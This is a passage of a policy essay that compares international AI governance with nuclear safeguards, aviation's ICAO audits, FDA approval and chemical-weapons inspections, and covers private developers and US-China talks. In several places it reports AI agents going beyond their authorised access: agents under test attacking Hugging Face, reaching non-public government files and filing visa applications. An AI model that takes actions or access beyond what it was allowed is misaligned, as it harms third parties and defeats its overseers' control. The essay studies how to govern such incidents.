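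AI regulators have already set similar thresholds. The EU uses 10^25 operations, and Belfield describes 10^26 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Regulators use compute as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after training. Compute is a looser proxy than enrichment because enriching uranium further always brings a country closer to a bomb, while a small model can be more dangerous than a larger one if its developer used better methods.

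Röhrlich adds that the states that built the non-proliferation system adopted the measures they could agree on, even if others would have been more foolproof. She also writes that when President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the new world order. An AI agency could be founded for equally mixed motives and still be worth having. Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints.

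*Going Nuclear?*, by David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, credits the IAEA's success to a secretariat with some independence from governments and to the agency's combination of political work and technical expertise. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the agency inspects private as well as public sites. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States when he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

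They contrast the IAEA with the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020. Its terms of reference barred it from developing high-level norms or policy, and its steering committee took this to mean experts could not study governance, broadly understood. The experts chose their own projects, and in most countries they had little contact with the governments that had nominated them. Bryson was one of the experts, so she is well informed but not neutral.

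Backovsky and Bryson want governments to found a central AI agency soon. The IAEA had 13 years to build up its expertise before the NPT came into force in 1970 and gave it a much larger job. This is a good reason to start early, but it also shows that such an agency may mature more slowly than the technology.

### After the strikes on Iran

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours creating such a body in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran. He thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because the world has only one TSMC and one ASML. He and Belfield both co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

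Brundage says an AI agency may be necessary but not enough. It would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had the nuclear equivalent of both, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but the strikes happened anyway. Similarly, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, within weeks of ElBaradei's report.

Wasil adds that the IAEA relies on the Security Council for enforcement, where any permanent member can veto action. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for chemical weapons, suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but the Security Council took no stronger action because Russia supported Syria.

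Even a trusted agency would have trouble with what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors can track large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon, which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about. Brundage thinks an AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest hundred, and might not notice a company disabling a safety feature to speed up its research. Breakout times could also be much shorter. Iran's was about a year under the 2015 agreement, whereas an AI developer might make some dangerous changes in hours or even seconds. Brundage is unsure how common such changes would be, and hopes AI systems could do some of the auditing.

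He also thinks the 2015 agreement could plausibly have prevented the crisis if it had survived, but the United States withdrew in 2018. An agency can report whether a state is complying with an agreement, but governments have to offer terms that make compliance worthwhile.

### Skills that might transfer

Defenders also argue that the people who run these institutions have skills AI governance needs. Belfield writes that decades of arms control have given the main powers deep expertise in monitoring adversaries. Wasil points to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which spreads information quickly during a nuclear emergency and helps countries ask for assistance. He thinks a similar centre could keep communication channels working in an AI emergency. The same reasoning applies to biosecurity staff, who inspect laboratories, judge how dangerous a pathogen is and tell the public about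 outbreaks.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear expertise can transfer to assessing threats from AI. Anthropic says it has worked since 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But the government specialists were assessing a danger they already understood, so their work does not show that nuclear specialists could judge whether a model can evade its developer's control.

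Krawec is a smaller example. In 2025 she gave a talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory on IAEA open-source methods, and her study applies those methods to AI. Nuclear inspectors are also learning about AI, but staff at the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* in Vienna discussed it as a tool for checking nuclear programmes. Using AI to inspect a reactor takes different skills from inspecting an AI developer.

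In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States consider nuclear arms control a satisfactory template for military AI, but say the field is unprepared for it. They describe how inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20 and SS-25, because a treaty banned only the SS-20. Specialists developed equipment that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from an AI system in advance, and they want AI researchers to take a leading role in the work.

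Negotiating, protecting confidential information and running an emergency line probably transfer better than measurement does. Sharing safety methods may be harder than the example of permissive action links suggests. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

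### If the critics are right about software

If inspectors cannot tell how many copies of a model exist, Belfield would have to give up one of his more ambitious ideas. He proposes that a project led by the United States could train a model and send its weights to licensed companies in allied countries, as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. An international agency could oversee the transfers and monitor the companies to prevent copying. Inspectors could check the companies' locks, access records and staff vetting, but they could not confirm afterwards that nobody had made a copy. Brundage wants inspectors to make sure that nobody smuggles weights out on thumb drives, which would be difficult for the same reason.

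Controls on chips would lose less, though Hatz notes two weaknesses that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium, and the release of trained weights could undermine controls on hardware. Governments might therefore use chips to monitor or slow the training of new models, but not to recall models that have already spread. Mauricio Baker, a researcher on verification, thinks AI checks could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focus on hardware. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable methods, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

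An emergency centre, voluntary incident reports and an open-source database do not require anyone to count copies of AI models, so they would be useful even if the critics are right. They could warn governments of trouble and help them respond, but they could not assure a government that its rivals were obeying a limit, which is the main reason to want an IAEA. Defenders who want that assurance have to rely on monitoring chips, and on Belfield's assumption that the most dangerous models will continue to need huge numbers of them.

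## The case for other models: aviation, product safety and technical standards

Some critics of the nuclear model would rather borrow from the bodies and treaties that govern ordinary commercial technology. In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz suggest the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. These cover medicines, aircraft, radio equipment and ships, which many countries and companies already have. Kahn and Horowitz also want existing regulators, such as those for consumer products and bank loans, to adapt their rules to AI.

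Aviation is the most popular of these examples. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said AI may eventually need a similar safety regime, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

### How ICAO works

ICAO grew out of a conference in Chicago in late 1944. The United States led the world in aircraft production and wanted airlines to compete freely on international routes, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled the argument, and countries still exchange landing rights through bilateral deals. But the technical subcommittees agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licences, and ICAO opened in 1947 to maintain the shared rules.

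ICAO's members agree on technical standards, which now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. Agreement can be slow, which Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, blames on the need for unanimity (Zawya, *Aviation 2.0*, 2026).

Each country then writes the standards into its own law, and its aviation authority, not ICAO, certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that other members must accept a country's certificates for aircraft and crews if its requirements meet the international minimum. A jet registered in Kenya therefore doesn't need a new airworthiness certificate to land in Paris.

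This makes every country dependent on the others' regulators, so ICAO has audited them since 1999. Its auditors work through a list of 790 questions about a country's laws, staff, inspections and handling of safety problems, and calculate a score:

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply) × 100

ICAO scores a country's safety oversight by the percentage of applicable audit questions that its auditors mark satisfactory. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. Accident investigation was the weakest area, at about 56 per cent. ICAO had never audited six countries, including Somalia and Yemen.

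Other governments, not the auditors, impose the penalty for a poor audit, using their control over their own airports and airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates a country's ability to oversee its airlines, not the airlines themselves, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. If the country fails, its airlines cannot add services to the United States. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights but not start new ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

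The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines as of June 2026. The EU banned 126 of them because aviation authorities in 16 countries had not overseen safety adequately, regardless of each airline's own merits.

Losing access seems to push governments to improve. The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, but by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries met ICAO standards, according to the Federal Register (2022). This comparison overstates the improvement, because since 2013 the FAA has stopped listing countries with no recent air links to the United States. Kyrgyzstan is a clearer case. In June 2026 the EU removed all Kyrgyz airlines from its list of banned carriers in recognition of 20 years of progress in oversight, according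 to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

### Certifying countries instead of AI companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed applying this system to AI and called it "jurisdictional certification". An International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation of AI met shared standards, but would leave certifying companies and their AI systems to national regulators. The proposal also draws on the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

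Members would agree to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or use it in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major countries and using these trade rules to draw in others.

The import ban would be harder to enforce than a flight ban. An aircraft displays its registration and has to land, but nothing on a car shows which AI model helped to design its brakes, so customs officers would depend on the manufacturer's paperwork. Governments could more easily block an online service from an uncertified country, but they would struggle to stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

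A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Europe can do without a small foreign airline much more easily than without American AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Countries that depend on American systems could certify one another, but they would struggle to threaten the United States with exclusion.

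In November 2026 the newsletter Regroup Playbook argued for an "ICAO for AI", drawing a different lesson from Chicago. It proposes handling safety rules and interoperability globally, and leaving disputes about export controls and access to compute to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. It also praises aviation's practice of keeping accident investigations separate from legal blame, which encourages people to report mistakes.

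As an example of a good rulebook, the newsletter cites the procedures prepared for a breakdown in American air traffic control, which were used during a failure that month. Over four hours, more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air followed them and landed safely. AI has little preparation of this kind, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June when the company had to switch off two models for everyone.

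Leaving chips out of the global agreement might make it easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, but it would also remove one of the penalties that Trager and his co-authors rely on. Safety and commerce may also be harder to separate in AI than in aviation. At the Chicago conference, New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, joked that "everybody is against bad weather". But a rule that delays the release of a powerful AI model until it passes tests slows the leading company and helps its rivals catch up, so governments may disagree about it for commercial reasons.

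### Approval before sale, and technical standards

The FDA requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The company submits its laboratory results, and the agency has 30 days to object before human trials start. Trials usually proceed from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then decides whether the evidence justifies approval for a particular use, and can withdraw approval later. An AI regulator could put the same burden of proof on developers.

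A regulator who checked models only before public release would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. The agency's check before human trials is a closer precedent, since an AI regulator could review the containment of a dangerous test before it began.

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI model has no single use for a regulator to approve, and developers often change it after release. Biometric Update reports that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University prefers a narrower system to licensing. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator of models with serious cyber capabilities that people could foreseeably misuse, and the regulator would review its assessment after updates. This would not affect most small developers, although someone would still have to decide which capabilities were serious. Some scholars in Hatz's review suggest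 splitting the work between private auditors and public bodies. The auditors would check a company's management and security under public supervision, and the public bodies would run the tests that matter most for safety.

Technical standards have a more limited role. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, writes specifications that let equipment from different countries work together. Its security group increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. These include ways to identify an agent, record what it does and suspend it. The group can define these methods but cannot require companies to use them or punish those that don't.

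Companies may adopt standards voluntarily if a certificate helps them sell. An accredited private body checks whether the company meets the standard, and accreditation networks help other countries trust the result. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification would give AI systems easier access to foreign markets, avoid repeated checks and reduce their makers' legal risk. These networks already exist but would need to extend their work to AI.

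### Several bodies with no single head

Aviation already works somewhat like what political scientists call a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. ICAO sets standards, national authorities issue certificates, the United States and the EU decide whom to exclude, and pairs of governments negotiate routes.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a similar division for AI at the UN in September 2026, with a framework convention that would draw on the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes binding national laws, shared incident reports and a scientific panel, with IAEA-style inspections only for the most capable systems. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* favours a network of national and independent AI institutes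 that develop common testing methods without central control.

With several models, no single comparison has to fit every part of AI governance. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how to govern AI systems while people are using them, finds partial lessons in finance, medicines and aviation, and still finds some in arms control. A regime complex can also start without every government first accepting a new treaty.

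The disadvantage is that each body can assume another will deal with the hard problems. Governments can also move a dispute to whichever forum suits them. In 2018, UN talks on cyber security split into a Russian-sponsored track and an American-backed one. Both reaffirmed the same 11 voluntary norms in 2021, and the permanent forum that followed still has no binding rules. Aviation avoids some of this because Article 33 gives countries a reason to care about the quality of one another's certificates. AI institutions have no similar duty yet to recognise one another's tests, so a company that passes a test in Singapore may have to be tested again in Brussels.

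### How much of aviation's system fits AI

The test for nuclear safeguards, whether they depend on a feature that AI lacks, also applies to aviation. Aviation's safety system depends on accidents that people notice, agreed ways to measure airworthiness, and companies that want certificates.

A plane crash leaves wreckage, and investigators usually know where and when it happened. Some AI failures are obvious, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but others are discovered only if a company or victim looks for them. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics site. A later review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. An agent that leaves no clear trace might escape notice. Even when an accident is visible, people learn little from it without competent investigators, and the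 ICAO audits show that many countries lack them.

The lack of agreed measurements is more serious. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what AI tests should measure than about the outcomes of a drug trial or the standards for an aircraft. AI capabilities also change quickly, so an audit can soon be out of date. Aviation regulators have the same problem with AI in aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), specialists in aviation certification acknowledge that their existing frameworks break down for AI systems. The paper suggests that some of the frameworks' requirements could still apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave.

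Audits modeled on ICAO's could begin before scientists agree on how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. ICAO's auditors check whether a national aviation authority has legal powers, qualified staff and a way to make companies fix problems, rather than inspecting every aircraft. Auditors could check most of the same things at an AI regulator today. But a well-run regulator with no reliable test for dangerous capabilities might score well and still approve a dangerous model.

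Some AI companies want common rules, partly because different national standards raise their costs. But they have less incentive than airlines to adopt them, because an airline needs approval to fly abroad, while an AI company can usually sell abroad without a safety certificate. Governments could strengthen the incentive by requiring certificates for public contracts or market access.

### A secret project run by a state

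These systems would do little about a government that deliberately built a dangerous AI system in secret. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) exempts aircraft used by the military, customs or police, requiring only that countries consider the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for them. Trager and his co-authors leave military and intelligence AI out of their proposal because they expect it to need different regulation. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems made only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exemptions recur across the countries it studied, often with unpublished rules in their place.

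ICAO's audits also rely on cooperation. Countries had ten audits or related activities postponed between 2022 and 2024. Such delays may be tolerable when most governments want safe airlines, but a government with something to hide could use them to conceal it. Certification could even help such a government, by letting it buy advanced chips openly and then move some of them to a military laboratory.

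Refusing chips to uncertified countries might slow a secret project in a country that could not make its own chips. To find a secret project in a certified country, inspectors would need to look for undeclared data centres and check what the declared ones were doing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares such inspections to IAEA safeguards and treats them as more intrusive than ICAO's monitoring. The aviation model could therefore be a starting point for addressing accidents at private companies, but guarding against a secret state programme would still require part of the nuclear model.

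## Can treaties between states bind privately built AI?

Only states can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or be held responsible for breaking it. Critics of the nuclear model argue that such treaties suit technology that a government owns or directs. Private firms build most frontier AI, so a government could sign an AI treaty yet control very little of what the treaty covers.

People who object that treaties can't bind private AI developers may mean that there is no legal way to do it, or that governments don't want to. Better legal mechanisms could solve the first problem, but they wouldn't make a government regulate companies it prefers to leave alone.

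### How an obligation reaches a company

Nuclear law has long allowed private ownership. The US Congress let private companies run reactors under licence in 1954 and own fissile material from 1964, four years before the NPT opened for signature. Article III of the treaty applies safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction", whoever owns the plant.

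Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company whose shares trade on the Tokyo stock exchange, is a typical case. Japan accepted safeguards when it joined the NPT and settled the details in an agreement with the IAEA. Parliament wrote the duties into national law. The nuclear regulator lets Kansai Electric run its reactors only if the company keeps accounts of its fuel. The company reports changes in its fuel inventory, the government passes the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors visit the plant to check them. The regulator can shut down an operator that refuses to cooperate, and the IAEA can hold Japan responsible if the regulator does nothing.

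This chain depends on the regulator finding out what the company knows. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. Japan had laws, licences and a regulator, but it learned of the problem from a man who had inspected the reactors for General Electric, an American contractor.

With AI, firms hold more of the expertise and nearly all the evidence. A regulator investigating what an AI agent did needs records of its actions, which are usually on the developer's servers. Between May and August 2026, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report relayed by MeriTalk (2026). Even when a government owns the website, it may need the developer to explain what happened.

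### Chesterman on private power

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, that private ownership undermines AI governance. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. When Chesterman wrote, about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier.

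In 2021 Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. He now thinks the greatest problem with such an agency may be that international organisations are badly suited to including companies directly, and often strongly oppose it. Governments could include companies anyway, as the World Economic Forum does in its AI Governance Alliance, or use competition law to make them smaller. Chesterman says that only China has succeeded in breaking up its technology firms, and that this cut their share value by trillions of dollars.

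The Chinese example is weaker than he suggests. Alibaba announced a split into six business groups in 2023, but it called off the separation of its cloud division the same year and is still one company. Some international organisations also let businesses take part. Employers vote alongside governments and trade unions in the International Labour Organization, and technology firms can join the ITU as non-voting members.

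Chesterman's figures show who pays for AI research and who employs the researchers, but a state can regulate a company that is richer and better informed than its regulator. Two of the three causes he gives for weak governance concern whether governments are willing to act. Governments fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and international cooperation has broken down on many subjects, including climate change. He also thinks those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, which would be true of the United States even if the government owned every AI laboratory.

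### Private factories and international inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better test than the NPT because private companies make most of the world's industrial chemicals, and negotiators wrote the treaty with those companies in mind. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to enforce this through criminal law. Each member must also appoint a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

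The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 consists of nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with few peaceful uses. Each country may hold no more than one tonne of them altogether, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that have commercial uses but could also be used as weapons or turned into them. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and companies now use it to make plastics.

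A company that handles more than a set amount in a year must declare it to its government, which reports to the OPCW. Above a set amount, usually a higher one, inspectors may visit. The convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds.

| Chemical | Company must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
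| Ingredients for weapons in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Inspectors check that a plant's activities match its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for 96 hours. At plants handling Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, they give 120 hours' notice and may stay for 24 hours.

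The OPCW's programme for 2019 provided for 241 inspections of this kind: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 19 at Schedule 3 plants and 169 at plants making unlisted chemicals. Several thousand sites were open to inspection, so inspectors could visit only a small share of them. The treaty also limits how many visits one country can receive each year for the last two groups:

maximum visits = 3 + 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, up to 20

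A country with 100 declared sites can receive eight visits, and one with 340 or more reaches the limit of 20. Countries with large chemical industries can therefore receive the fewest visits per site.

A Confidentiality Annex protects trade secrets. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs to do its job, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. During a visit, the host country may point out sensitive equipment, documents or areas unrelated to the inspection, and may protect them as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The director-general can waive the legal immunity of an employee who leaks secrets, but the annex frees the OPCW itself from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company cannot recover its losses from the organisation.

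These arrangements show that a treaty can put international inspectors inside private factories, but that their access depends heavily on national law. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to companies until October 1998, and inspectors first visited American industrial plants in 2000. The Senate barred the OPCW from taking samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, and the 1998 law allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

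The American chemical industry campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had no wish to sell chemical weapons, and from 2000 the convention barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The industry's trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

The precedent fits AI least well on industry support. Chemical firms gave up a product they did not want to sell, whereas a treaty on frontier AI might limit its developers' most valuable product. Those developers would therefore be harder to win over, and any who opposed the treaty could use their money and expertise to fight the national law it depends on.

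### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

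Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* adds that he asked for ways for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, called for stronger standards on disclosing incidents. He thought the biggest risk was the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and defended open-source models as a remedy.

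Companies can safely ask for rules they don't expect governments to adopt. Chesterman suspects that some large firms also want friendly regulation that raises their competitors' costs. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race. He called the race "the product of choices" by the companies and urged governments to set binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

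A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry, and that nobody spoke for civil society. Many Council members said that their work should not intrude on other UN agencies that deal with AI.

Besides hearing briefings, the Council could in principle order governments to regulate AI developers, without waiting for each country to ratify a treaty. It did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that stop private individuals and groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. But the United States can veto any such resolution, and the day before the meeting President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

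### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it in court.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each must set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop its models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent board committee must meet to review compliance.

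The accord resembles the nuclear chain in having records, outside inspection and a responsible operator. But each AI company hires its own auditor, and no public authority can withdraw a licence because the companies don't need one. The accord leaves it to the companies to act on what the auditors find, though board members who ignored serious problems could face angry shareholders or lawsuits.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a task force that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. In an interview that month, Clayton said a company was responsible if its product hacked a website, and that people wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due at the beginning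 of February.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue in September. China's commerce ministry said it was held within the two countries' trade negotiations (Wallstreetcn 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

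When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China while America was ahead.

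An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes both measures as confidence-building, because neither restricts either country or includes verification. The closest precedents are the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up. Such arrangements can be useful even when relations are bad, as in 2016, when President Obama used one to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

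Before the November talks, both sides suggested practical subjects. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. Agreed consequences for failing to report would have made the channel more than voluntary.

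Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his usual opposition to regulation, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both American and Chinese accounts of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

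Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American side has not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even a precise rule on military decisions would bind the two armed forces but would not cover most private development. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

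The governments had scheduled a separate session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but neither appears to have published any result from it by early December. Three days before the session, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring private companies directly into the talks.

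Diplomats alone cannot fix one weakness in the incident channel. If a private company's AI agents entered a Chinese power grid, Washington could reassure Beijing only if it knew what had happened, and the company would probably know first. A government that does not require companies to report incidents may have nothing accurate to pass on. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investment fund founder Stephen Wu asking who would sit at each end of the line, but it matters just as much who would report incidents to them.

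### Unable or unwilling

The United States and China have both shown that they can control private AI companies. China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with regulators since 2023. The United States made Anthropic suspend access to two models in June 2026, and its export licences limit which chips Nvidia can sell to China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes further American restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent computing power in foreign data centres. When Trump announced the guardrails, he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. A government that can tell companies where to build could also require them to admit inspectors, if it passed the necessary law.

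The evidence therefore points mainly to governments' unwillingness to bind their firms to international rules. American policy in other areas fits this explanation. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention obliges members to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials, and in 2008 Siemens agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle cases in the United States and Germany. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the American anti-bribery law for several months. He had already withdrawn from a 2021 OECD agreement on a minimum tax for large companies, according to the IPS Journal article.

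A government that fears losing its lead might accept inspections if its rivals did too and it could check that they complied. That is why Amodei asked the Security Council for verification, and why the chemical treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

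Even a willing government would have trouble regulating some firms. It could license a developer that kept its model on its own servers, but an open-weight model would have no single operator to license once released. Regulators would also need staff who could question a developer's account of its own tests. According to the IPS Journal article, few countries have an AI ministry, and none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". Governments could treat that as a reason to hire experts and require companies to report to them.

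## What inspectors would measure: uranium, chips or model weights

A government that agreed to admit inspectors would still have to decide what they should measure. Nuclear inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium. AI inspectors could examine chips, training runs or the weights of finished models. That choice would determine what inspectors could assure other governments of, and for how long.

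### How nuclear accounts work

Safeguards accounting compares the nuclear material a plant should hold with what it does hold. The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for". Usually about once a year, the plant's operator measures all the nuclear material on site and inspectors check the result.

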